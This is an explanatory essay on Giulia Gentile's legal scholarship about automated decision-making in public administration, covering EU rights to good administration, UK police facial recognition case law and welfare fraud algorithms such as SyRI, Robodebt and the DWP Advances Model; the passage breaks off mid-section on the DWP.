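# Giulia Gentile on automated decision-making in public administration and the rule of law

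## Gentile's work on the digitised state and the law behind it

Governments increasingly use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who may cross a border and whom to investigate. Giulia Gentile, a lecturer at Essex Law School who writes on the constitutional law of the European Union, argues that nothing guarantees that a state using artificial intelligence (AI) for such work will respect non-discrimination, the independence of its judges or the rule of law. The rule of law here means that public power must have a basis in law, follow known rules and be open to challenge before independent courts. Gentile made this claim about courts and state administration generally in a 2023 interview for the LSE.

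The claim is more modest than it may sound, because it would hold even if a given system worked impeccably, as long as nothing ensured that it did. In the interview, Gentile bases the claim on bias. People produce the data, the data reflects their preferences, and systems that learn from it reproduce those preferences. This is a good start to an argument about discrimination, but it supports the claim about the rule of law much less, because an unbiased program could still operate without legal authority or produce decisions that nobody can explain. The support for that part of the claim is in the rest of her work.

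Gentile thinks software may worsen the bias already present in human officials' decisions "because of its exponential nature". She presumably means its reach, since a skewed model affects everyone's files, not just those handled by one prejudiced official. She acknowledges that judges are biased too, and that software can look like a remedy.

Some scholars of EU public law are more hopeful. In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that public bodies can make such systems comply with the rule of law, starting with a legal basis that specifies in some detail what a system may do. Gentile could agree with all of that, since compliance is possible but not guaranteed if it depends on someone writing the right law first.

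### From judicial protection to the digitised state

Gentile came to AI through her work on legal remedies. Her doctoral thesis, completed at King's College London in 2021, dealt with competing conceptions of effectiveness in EU law. Much of what she published around it concerns effective judicial protection, the EU principle that anyone whose EU-law rights are violated must have a real remedy before an independent court. She, Matteo Bonelli and Mariolina Eliantonio edited two volumes on that principle, one about the Court of Justice of the EU and one about national courts.

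In *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence* (2022), Gentile starts from the Court's position that courts without independence cannot protect EU rights, and asks what happens to that independence when, for instance, foreign companies store or process judicial data. She has also looked beyond courts to the state as a whole, in a joint project with Orla Lynskey on public values in privately digitised services.

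Digitising that state is official EU policy. A 2022 declaration by the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission includes a right to online access to key public services, as Lancos recounts in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe* (2026).

Gentile's writing belongs to digital constitutionalism, a body of scholarship that applies constitutional limits on power to digital technology and to the states and companies that control it. In *Digital Constitutionalism*, De Gregorio and Pollicino (2024) attribute the need for a new label to the power of large technology companies. Constitutional law developed on the assumption that public authorities held the power that needed limiting, but these companies now regulate speech, settle disputes and supply systems that public services run on. De Gregorio and Pollicino want to keep the old principles and reinterpret them for this setting, so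 that checks reach corporate as well as state power. They admit that the project is at an early stage.

### What automated decision-making covers

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make a decision about a person or influence one that an official makes. This definition is deliberately wide. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the law firm Burges Salmon likewise counted even simple algorithms as AI because they can raise similar risks. The example of Elena, an invented claimant who applies for housing benefit, shows where the software is used.

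Fixed-rule software calculates whether a claimant meets set criteria. Suppose the regulations exclude households with an income above €1,500 a month and Elena declares €1,540. The program refuses her claim, and anyone with the regulations can check the result. The danger is that a programmer can in effect rewrite the rule for every claimant, for example by treating a one-off back payment as monthly income.

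A risk score is used later and works differently. Suppose Elena did qualify and has received the benefit for a year. A model trained on old fraud investigations compares her file with those cases and gives it a score of 87 out of 100. An official sees the score, opens an inquiry and suspends the payments. Formally, a human made the decision, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the official did more than read the score, and the official may not always be sure either.

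A decision is fully automated when no official is involved, whatever the technique. For example, a score passes a threshold, the system stops the benefit and a letter goes out. Even a simple income check is fully automated if no official reads its refusals before they are sent. The difference matters in law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection statute, requires a human in most instances of automated decision-making, as Gentile and the Leiden legal scholar Melanie Fink point out in a short essay, *Article 41* (2023).

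Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, also uses two hypothetical cases in which a machine stands between the authority and the individual. Efficiency improves in both, but both also have shortcomings, starting with the right to be heard.

### How the safeguards depend on one another

Elena has, in principle, four protections, and each needs the one before it.

Legality requires a public body to act only within powers that the law defines precisely enough. If a statute only allows the benefits office to "verify claims", it is unclear whether the office may score claimants for fraud risk. This is why Galetta and Hofmann want the legal basis to describe the system's capabilities in advance. If the legal basis is vague, Elena also has no public text from which she could learn that the scoring exists.

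She therefore needs transparency. Fink and Gentile trace the opacity of algorithms to intellectual property rights, a lack of expert knowledge and the algorithms themselves. They ask, without settling the question, whether the principle of transparency might require access to training data and source code, which would go well beyond the usual debate about explanations.

The duty to give reasons requires a public body to explain a decision well enough for the person affected to understand and contest it, which the body cannot do if it does not understand the decision itself. Fink and Gentile imagine a border officer who turns a traveller away because an AI system has classified the traveller as a security risk. If the officer cannot see which factors led to that classification, the only explanation the officer can give is "because the AI system said so", which in their view falls short of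 what EU law requires.

Judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, depends on those reasons. The Court of Justice held in *Elf Aquitaine* that a statement of reasons must be clear enough for the court to assess legality and for the person affected to judge whether the decision is sound. A judge who sees only Elena's 87 cannot tell whether it reflects undeclared income or her postcode, and so cannot enforce the principle of legality.

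Fink and Gentile explicitly connect reasons to review, but the earlier links in the chain are more implicit in their essay. A failure at one link can itself sometimes give a claimant grounds to sue, provided she finds out about it, because EU courts can annul a decision solely for inadequate reasons.

### Articles 41 and 47 of the Charter

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union binds EU bodies, and member states when they implement EU law. Article 47 guarantees effective judicial protection through a right to a remedy before an independent court. Article 41 sets out the right to good administration, which applies earlier, while the authority is still deciding. It includes a hearing before any individual measure that would harm the person, access to one's own file, reasons for the decision, and compensation for damage.

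For the hearing to be real, the authority must consider the person's views and reflect them in its reasons. Fink and Gentile leave open whether a human must conduct the hearing or an automated tool could, though they suggest that human intervention may be what preserves the right. They are more pessimistic about compensation. EU courts award it only for sufficiently serious breaches, and they have treated reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment as a relevant factor. If judges applied the same reasoning to reliance on software, claims over AI-assisted decisions would be unlikely to succeed.

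Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The Court of Justice has occasionally hinted at a broader reach, but more often it reads the text literally and excludes the member states. National authorities acting within the scope of EU law instead have a duty of good administration under an unwritten general principle. Outside that scope, a claimant depends on national law and human rights treaties. Elena's housing benefit would often fall outside that scope, at least where no EU statute such as the GDPR applies. So would decisions by the British public bodies in Gentile's work, since the Charter is no longer part of UK law.

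One of Fink and Gentile's own examples shows how easily Article 41 can be confused with the general principle. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System partly automates decisions on the entry of non-EU nationals, and its rules provide only for an appeal after refusal. Fink and Gentile therefore expect Article 41 to secure a hearing for travellers. But under those rules national units take the refusal decisions, so a traveller would probably have to invoke the general principle instead.

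The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, gives Article 41 some institutional backing where EU bodies themselves are concerned. In March 2024 the Ombudsman launched an initiative on the European Commission's use of AI in decision-making, covering accuracy, bias, explainability and human oversight, according to Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025).

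Legislation fills the gap only in part. When Fink and Gentile wrote in 2023, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and they objected that it gave people no right to demand an explanation from the users of AI systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 contains such a right for certain high-risk systems, so that part of their comparison is out of date. It also requires public bodies that deploy AI to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Yet the survey *European Union* (2026) notes that the Act is not a framework for automated administrative decisions as such, so much still depends on the right to good administration.

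In 2023, Gentile edited a symposium on whether Article 41 can serve that purpose, *Safeguarding the Right to Good Administration in the Age of AI*, for the Digital Constitutionalist blog with Fink and Simona Demková, also of Leiden. The contributors met in Florence that October. According to Leiden University's *Expert Roundtable on 'The Future of EU Public Law'*, the programme ranged from the limits of good administration as a principle to tax, border management and the French and British experience.

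In *Resh(AI)ping good administration*, Sanchez-Graells raises a serious objection to relying on the Charter at all. Articles 41 and 47 protect individuals one at a time, and only once an authority is about to decide something about them. With AI, the choice that settles Elena's case may come months earlier, when the office buys and configures the system, and she cannot challenge that choice in the abstract. If the system is faulty, thousands of people acquire the same claim at once and may overwhelm the courts. Gentile does not make this argument, but it suggests that the four protections could all work and still come too late.

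### Her writings by date and type

Gentile's solo work is mostly about courts. Her chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (2026), for example, starts from two problems facing courts worldwide, inefficiency and contested authority. She has mostly written about administration with others. The four-page essay on Article 41, which she and Fink wrote in equal shares, is the closest she comes to a direct statement on ADM by public bodies. She also wrote a policy brief on the Estonian justice system with Marta Cantero Gamito, *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (2023). The selection below draws mainly on her University of Essex staff profile, *Dr Giulia Gentile*.

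| Year | Work | Type | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 2023 | *Article 47 of the EU Charter and Effective Judicial Protection* | Two books | Co-edited with Bonelli and Eliantonio |
| 2022 | *Deficient by Design?*, on GDPR enforcement | Journal article | Co-authored with Lynskey |
| 2022 | *AI in the Courtroom and Judicial Independence* | Blog post | Gentile alone |
| 2023 | *Article 41: The Right to Good Administration* | Essay | Fink and Gentile |
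| 2023 | *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* | Policy brief | Cantero Gamito and Gentile |
| 2023 | *Safeguarding the Right to Good Administration in the Age of AI* | Blog symposium | Co-edited with Demková and Fink |
| Undated | Evidence to the Science and Technology Committee | Parliamentary evidence | Co-authored with Andrew Murray |
| 2024 | *Does Big Brother Exist?*, on facial recognition in the UK | Book chapter | Gentile alone |
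| 2024 | *Preserving Public Values in the Automated State* | Blog series | Co-edited with Raghavan, Sinclair and Lynskey |
| 2025 | Submission of evidence | Written evidence | Co-authored with Lorna Woods |
| 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* | Book chapter | Gentile alone |
| 2026 | *The EU Social Contract and Digitisation* | Paper | Gentile alone |

The 2026 paper on the social contract shares its theme with EXPRESS2, an EU-funded project in which Gentile leads the work on digitisation. Social contract theories traditionally base political authority on the tacit consent of the governed. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, EXPRESS2 proposes an "express" contract, in which EU institutions and individuals openly negotiate their rights and obligations. By May 2025 the digitisation team had completed a legal review of EU regulation and its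 implications for governance.

Judging by the project's own questions, the "alignment challenge" in the paper's subtitle seems to be whether the EU's institutional response to digitisation fits the goals and values of the social contract, not how AI models are trained. The project also looks beyond public bodies. The University of Essex's *EXPRESS2 Coffee Forum* (2026), which announces a March 2026 workshop, lists people's greater vulnerability to automated decision-making alongside the political influence of online platforms and the geopolitics of digital regulation. Gentile's team planned to present preliminary findings at the workshop, and the project as a whole was to produce two reports and a set of policy recommendations.

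## Legality and public control in policing and privately supplied services

Sanchez-Graells's objection to choices made before any individual case arises applies both to a public body's purchase of a system and to the powers under which the body uses it. Gentile examines these powers mainly through police facial recognition, and purchasing mainly through courts and schools.

### A patchwork of rules on facial recognition

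Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces in a database. Gentile argues in *Does Big Brother Exist?* that the United Kingdom's law on its use is fragmented and incomplete. A police force that wants to scan a crowd has to consider the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act 2018, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice made under the 2012 Act, guidance from the data protection regulator and the force's own policies. The security industry's trade association has also published advice. Gentile finds no clear legislation on when the police must not use the technology, what they have to tell people, or what remedy someone has if the police abuse it.

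Gentile complains in part that the statutes binding the police are general, while the legal status of the more detailed guidance is unclear. For example, a chief constable must "have regard to" the Surveillance Camera Code, but breaching it does not in itself make anyone liable. The Code does not constrain private users such as shops, and she doubts that this lighter treatment is justified.

Gentile overstates how far facial recognition has spread. She opens the chapter with more than six million CCTV cameras and treats them all as able to match faces against a database, but the Metropolitan Police was still piloting fixed live facial recognition cameras, in Croydon, in early 2026. Her legal argument doesn't depend on the number of cameras, because a police force needs a legal basis to use even one facial recognition van.

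### The Bridges case

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had twice been near police cameras running a system called AFR Locate. The campaign group Liberty supported his claim.

South Wales Police used the facial recognition system AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. For each deployment, officers compiled a watchlist of people they were looking for, usually 400 to 800, mostly from custody photographs. Cameras on vans or posts then filmed passers-by. The software isolated each face, measured its features and scored its similarity to the faces on the watchlist. If a score passed a set threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but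 misses more of the people on the list. The software deleted unmatched faces almost immediately.

The police facial recognition system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people the police had no interest in. On the day Bridges walked down Cardiff's Queen Street in December 2017, one of the three watchlists included effectively every suspect in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests.

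Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and any interference with it must be "in accordance with the law". A lower court thought that data protection law, the Surveillance Camera Code and the police force's own policies met this test, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law authorising it must be. It considered live facial recognition less intrusive than storing people's DNA but more intrusive than keeping written notes on public protests, because the technology was new and automated and processed sensitive data about crowds of people not under suspicion.

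The rules left individual officers too much discretion over two matters, which the judges called the "who question" and the "where question". One policy document allowed the police to add to the watchlist anyone they wanted intelligence about. The judges observed that this category could cover anybody of interest to the police. On location, the force could only point to a statement that it had tested the system in settings from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use it next.

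Gentile reads the judgment as an invitation to the legislator to settle both questions, but the judges asked for less. They said that a force's own policies can count as law for this purpose if the force publishes them, and that it was not for the court to choose between a national code and local policies. This allowed the police to repair the defect themselves.

Bridges won on two other grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's summary. First, South Wales Police wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8 when it wrote the data protection impact assessment that the law requires before high-risk processing. Second, the force breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy might discriminate. It had never checked, directly or through an independent tester, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that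 there was no clear evidence of such bias, but the duty still required the police to check for it, even though they had bought the software from a company.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the court thought the benefits potentially great and the effect on him negligible. It refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned. Gentile objects that this was soft scrutiny which considered neither necessity nor proportionality in the strict sense. She is right about necessity, which the judges never tested because Bridges's lawyers made no submissions on whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. But the judges did rule on whether the police had struck a fair balance, which is what proportionality in the strict sense means.

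The court's refusal to multiply the effect on each person by the number of people scanned deserves more criticism than Gentile gives it. Mass scanning affects a great many people slightly, so a court that considers one passer-by at a time will rarely find it excessive. The judges did leave room for a different approach if someone challenges a general policy, whereas Bridges had challenged two particular deployments.

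### Police facial recognition in 2026

The Metropolitan Police themselves answered the "who" and "where" questions for London in a policy they adopted in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as major events, and at places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for every deployment.

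Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy. In February 2024, before the policy existed, the system had mistaken Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother near London Bridge. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still let officers deploy the cameras across large parts of London, and that its reference to "operational experience" made the choice of hotspots subjective.

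They lost in the High Court in April 2026, in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The judges held that the phrase meant the force's collective, evidence-based experience rather than an officer's hunch, and that the safeguards were materially different from those in *Bridges*. They reasoned that a power can be broad if clear enough rules constrain its use.

According to Page in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, this was only the second major challenge of its kind in England and Wales. Its scope was narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, and the High Court stressed that it was not judging the technology's merits. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal.

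The ruling weakens Gentile's claim that the existing framework is insufficient, at least as a claim about what Article 8 requires in London. It does less to answer her wish for legislation, because the police force that uses the cameras also wrote the rules and can revise them, and Parliament has not voted on the cameras or the rules.

The government now wants legislation too. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes existing requirements as a "vast patchwork system". It promises a specific law, a statutory code of practice, independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Businesses would get a separate code, which partly addresses Gentile's point about private users. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*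 (2026), its formal response to a consultation, extends the plan to similar technologies and to public bodies other than the police.

Under the bill, police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". The judges in Bridges had mentioned a stricter possible limit, under which officers should have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be there. Wanted people could be present almost anywhere in a large city, so if the bill keeps the looser wording, it will again be unclear where police may use the technology.

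The plan's details are still missing. On 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Webster had also seen practice differ between police forces. The Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament.

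Gentile's chapter also describes the technology as having "limited benefits and high risks", and the claim of limited benefits now looks doubtful. The Home Office reports 173 arrests from the Croydon pilot between October 2025 and March 2026. It also reports that crime there fell 10.5% from the previous year, but this is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas. Even if the technology helps police catch many offenders, it could still lack a proper legal basis.

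### Private suppliers in courts and schools

South Wales Police ran its cameras on software from NEC, a Japanese company. Gentile looked for an account of how the force had chosen NEC and found only statements on the two organisations' websites. She concludes that the public cannot scrutinise how such partnerships come about, or how much power they give the company. The judges in Bridges could read the force's policies, but nobody had asked them to examine its choice of supplier.

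In her 2023 LSE interview, Gentile applies the same concern to courts. The British government developed Money Claim Online, a web service for bringing claims for money, with Kainos, a private company it chose through public procurement. In her account, companies bid to meet the authority's stated requirements, and the one that best matches them at the lowest price wins. She expects the same rules to govern AI tools for courts. She accepts that costs matter, but objects to putting them ahead of fairness, non-discrimination, transparency and accessibility when the purchase changes how people deal with the state.

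This description of procurement is a little too simple, since an authority can require accessibility. Accountability suffers when the authority doesn't. Suppose a courts ministry asks for a claims website that can handle a certain number of cases and doesn't mention people without a computer. One company includes a telephone service in its bid, while another leaves it out and charges less. The cheaper bid wins without anyone breaking the rules. A claimant who cannot get online then has nobody obvious to blame, because the ministry only has to defend the price.

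Gentile finds informal cooperation even more problematic. During the pandemic, Google supplied its education products to several British schools, and its software now processes pupils' data and shapes how thousands of children learn. She says no specific procedure or safeguard applied to the offer, presumably meaning the decision to adopt the products, since general data protection law covered the data. A tender at least produces stated requirements and a contract that someone can ask to see. In the Google case, no public body had to consider whether the company should have this role in schools, let alone publish an answer.

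Gentile says that in both cases neither the government nor any other public body carefully assessed how the technology would affect public services and values. She adds that such arrangements risk worsening poverty and inequality while strengthening the suppliers' market power. The interview contains no evidence for these larger effects, so they are best read as hypotheses.

### The DigiPublicValues project

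Gentile and Orla Lynskey, a professor of law and technology at University College London, addressed these questions in DigiPublicValues, a project that ran from October 2022 into 2023. CIVICA, a European university consortium, funded it with EU money. LSE Law School led the project, with researchers from the Hertie School in Berlin, the European University Institute in Florence and Bocconi University in Milan.

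Lynskey and Gentile (2024), in *Guest Blog Series*, wanted to understand how companies influence public services from within through the systems they supply. Earlier scholarship had mostly studied the reverse situation, in which private platforms perform public functions, such as Google's decisions on requests to remove search results. In a series of workshops, the team compared education, justice and migration. It identified five public values at stake: participation, proportionality, transparency, accountability and "publicness", meaning roughly the public character of the service itself. Francisco de Abreu Duarte, the contributor who examined publicness, concluded that it has no single definition.

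English law contains no general duty of transparency. *Looking back to look ahead*, the closing post that Gentile and her three co-editors wrote for the Socio-Legal Studies Association's blog, explains that what a public body must disclose depends, among other things, on the stage of the decision and the interest at stake. A parent who wants to know why a school adopted a product therefore cannot simply invoke a right to transparency. The rules also vary by sector. UK data protection law lets the authorities withhold information from migrants if disclosure would probably prejudice immigration control, whereas children have stronger protection than most people.

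DigiPublicValues was a comparative legal study and did not measure how often private supply damages a service, or how badly. Team members acknowledged the lack of such evidence. In *What does private sector involvement in government digitalisation mean for public values?*, Breaugh, Hammerschmid and colleagues (2023) found mostly isolated case studies, in which private involvement sometimes threatened public values and sometimes strengthened them, for instance through schemes that help people get online.

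*The role of soft law in the digital state* (Raghavan, 2024) connects private supply with vague legal powers. It describes how governments often buy digital systems by contract without much parliamentary debate, then run them on manuals, circulars and FAQs. India's national system for paying benefits directly into bank accounts, for example, rests on executive instructions rather than its own statute. Such documents bind officials, but individuals have little chance of enforcing them in court. Officials also often rewrite them to fit software updates. The facial recognition cases are a partial exception, because the judges treated published police policies as law.

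### Can public bodies hold suppliers to account?

Deirdre Curtin and Anna Morandini, both of the European University Institute, are more optimistic. They point out that a company enters a public service only because a public body lets it in, and that the body can refuse any supplier that does not guarantee transparency and accountability. In *Public Services Lost in Digitalisation* (2024), they want the public body to publish its aims and timetable before choosing a supplier, consider whether it will become dependent on the company, and make clear who is responsible for what. They also want outside overseers to be able to examine the system even if the supplier claims trade secrecy, which is also an issue in welfare fraud detection. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they argue, the public must be able to have the system terminated.

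This is a good argument that digitalisation need not destroy accountability. Gentile agrees, and the closing post she co-wrote endorses the point. She objects that public bodies buy systems without asking for such guarantees, but telling them to ask does not give them a reason to. In the courts example, a ministry that required audit rights and a telephone service would probably pay more, and it might struggle to justify the expense under rules that focus on value for money.

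The answer is weaker still for Google in schools. Curtin and Morandini are right in principle to insist that accountability cannot depend on whether an arrangement is formal. But a contract can secure guarantees only if somebody negotiates them, and a single school that needs to teach remotely next week has no bargaining power with Google. Even a well-drafted contract is primarily between the authority and the company, so a pupil or claimant may be unable to enforce it. According to the SLSA post, Sanchez-Graells, who wrote the series' contribution on procurement, also sees a need for new regulatory strategies beyond the existing contractual mechanisms.

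Bridges offers some support for each side. South Wales Police had to answer for software it had not written, so using a private supplier need not remove a public body's responsibility. But the force was answerable because of a statutory equality duty that applied regardless of its contract with NEC, and a campaigner backed by Liberty had to go to court to enforce that duty.

These arguments may soon be tested in practice in policing. The government proposes to buy police technology centrally through a new National Police Service, for economies of scale and faster deployment, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which announced an investigation into police technology on 25 November. A national buyer would have far more leverage over a company like NEC than one Welsh force had, and could insist on the guarantees that Curtin and Morandini want. However, the government's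 two stated advantages are cost and speed, and Gentile objected that procurement rewards value for money above everything else.

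## Transparency and reasons in welfare and benefits systems

The Metropolitan Police won in *Thompson and Carlo* largely because they had published rules that judges could read. Benefits authorities tend to publish much less about how they choose whom to investigate, and some argue that they have to keep their methods secret.

Elena's score of 87 shows how the grounds for a decision get lost. The model calculates it from her income, address, household and payment history, but the office tells her by letter only that payments have stopped while it checks her claim. She can't correct a mistake, because she doesn't know whether the problem is a payslip, a former tenant still registered at her flat or nothing she has done. If she calls, the official, like Fink and Gentile's border officer, may have no grounds to give her.

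This can happen for three reasons. The authority may keep its criteria secret, usually because it fears that claimants would learn to evade them. The model may be so complex that even its developers cannot explain why one file scored 87 and another 40. Or the official may not understand a tool that colleagues elsewhere understand well enough, because the official received no training and saw only the score. Publishing the criteria ends the secrecy, but it doesn't make a complex model easier to understand and does little to help an official who sees only a score. Fink and Gentile list similar causes, except that they mention intellectual property, while welfare authorities more often cite fraud.

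Gentile has not written about the following four cases in any depth, and her joint project on public values did not cover welfare. The closest link is a comparison of British and Dutch fraud detection by Alexandra Sinclair, a public lawyer, in the 2023 symposium that Gentile co-edited. Sinclair's arguments are her own, and this section uses the four cases as an independent test of Gentile's concerns.

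### SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system that linked personal data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment started it in 2014, according to HIIG's *SiRi's evil sister*. Public bodies that wanted to examine an area, often a poor neighbourhood, applied to use it. An agency called the Intelligence Bureau combined their data under pseudonyms and compared the result with a risk model. Ministry analysts checked the matches and sent risk reports to the participating bodies, which decided whether to investigate.

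In Rotterdam the system flagged 1,263 addresses as suspicious, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*. The law allowed 17 categories of data, with labels as broad as "housing data" and "debt data", and the judges who later examined the law could hardly think of any personal data that fell outside them.

In 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union confederation and two well-known authors sued the Dutch state over SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the state had not disclosed the risk model, its indicators or the threshold for a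 match, and it had no duty to tell people that the system had processed their data. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, count the ruling among the first to halt a welfare authority's automated system under Article 8.

The state chose to keep SyRI's workings secret, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. It told the court that the system used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, but the judges could not check this. Nobody outside the government could therefore establish whether SyRI used machine learning, or whether machine learning caused its failure. The secrecy also prevented the judges from determining whether the system discriminated. They identified a risk of bias and found that the safeguards did not address it. Some later accounts wrongly report that they condemned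 the system for targeting immigrants.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, warn that the ruling is limited to the circumstances of the case. The ruling also concerned privacy, not the duty to give reasons. A risk report is not yet a decision, so someone in Rotterdam whose address was flagged could not yet demand reasons. The privacy claim was useful because it let the court examine the system before anyone had lost a benefit through it.

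The state did not appeal, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that ministries had gone on profiling neighbourhoods in a similar way, using data on water and electricity use, bank accounts and debts. In some of these projects, the national benefits authorities picked out suspicious addresses with a risk model that had also played a part in the childcare benefits scandal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

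Perhaps because of such overlaps, people often treat the two affairs as one. The law reform charity JUSTICE did so in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, then separated them in an updated version in August 2021. SyRI belonged to the social affairs ministry, and a court stopped it. The childcare scandal brought down a government. It happened at the tax authority, which pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the account later.

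The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began around 2011 and 2012, according to a University of Antwerp summary, when the press reported that people living in other EU countries were collecting Dutch benefits they had no right to. The tax authority responded with tougher checks. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model that had "self-learning elements", in the words of the Birmingham legal scholar Karen Yeung. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the result as a loop in which the system singled out non-Dutch nationals more and more often.

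A civil servant then had to review each high-risk file by hand, but was not told why the score was high. This is the clearest case of officials not understanding their own tool, although the tax authority had set up the review that way. The officials demanded evidence from parents, often without explaining what was missing. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By then, JUSTICE reports, the authority had falsely accused more than 20,000 parents of fraud. The authority also admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

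The model helps explain whom the authority picked, but not why the consequences were so ruinous. Until 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court read the benefits statute as all or nothing. For example, a family that received €10,000 for a year of childcare but could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share would have had to repay the whole €10,000. Investigators also stopped payments to all the clients of childcare agencies they suspected, which did not require an algorithm. If the authority had published its model and attached a full explanation to every letter, some parents could have corrected errors in their files, but a parent who lacked a receipt would still have owed the full amount.

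Drawing on Dutch examples, Zajko (2026) argues that people often wrongly blame artificial intelligence for such problems, and that the dangers of welfare surveillance are more familiar than new. This is right about the repayments but less convincing about the selection, where a learning model could carry past suspicion of foreigners into future scores, though officials evidently did not need a model to treat dual nationality as suspicious.

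### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning, compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people declared while on benefits. When the two did not match and the person did not clear up the difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

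Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates that she was overpaid and sends her a debt notice. She has to find payslips that may be several years old to disprove the debt.

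Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the averages could not establish a debt. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people. Terry Carney's chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) puts the cost of the affair at A$1.8 billion. The judge who approved the class action settlement called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found "venality, incompetence and cowardice" in its July 2023 report, as Cambridge University Press' *Robogovt* (2025) notes.

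Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, yet the government didn't adequately explain where the figures came from. Carney compares this with a Swedish student welfare programme where case officers explained discrepancies and let people correct wrong information immediately. In Australia, external tribunals corrected only about 0.05% of robodebts. Part of the problem predated the scheme, because the benefits agency's debt calculations already came as printouts full of acronyms, laid out for the staff who typed in the data.

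Carney blames the rush to go digital and failures of governance, design and law, not automation "as such", since earlier digitisation had made the agency more efficient and protected it against some errors. But automation let the agency repeat one legal mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official looking at each case. An honest explanation would have helped more here than in the Netherlands. If a letter had included the sentence "we assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", the woman in the example would have known what to dispute, and any lawyer who read it would have seen the legal problem.

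Michigan had a worse version of the same failure. Its MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud in two years, and an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that the wording of the system's notices led people to admit to fraud by accident. Gilman concludes that hearings are of little use to claimants who cannot see how the system works.

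### Fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions

The British case is the only one of the four that clearly uses machine learning and is still in use. People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, usually wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. In the first year and a half after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began accepting these requests online, it received 100,000 suspected fraudulent ones, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

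The DWP responded with controls including the Advances Model, which it has used since about 2022. Developers trained it on past fraudulent claims for advances. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that the model gives each new request it assesses a risk score, and that staff review requests scoring above a threshold. Chichet's *AI in UK Public Services* reports that the DWP issued 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model profiled about a million people in a year.

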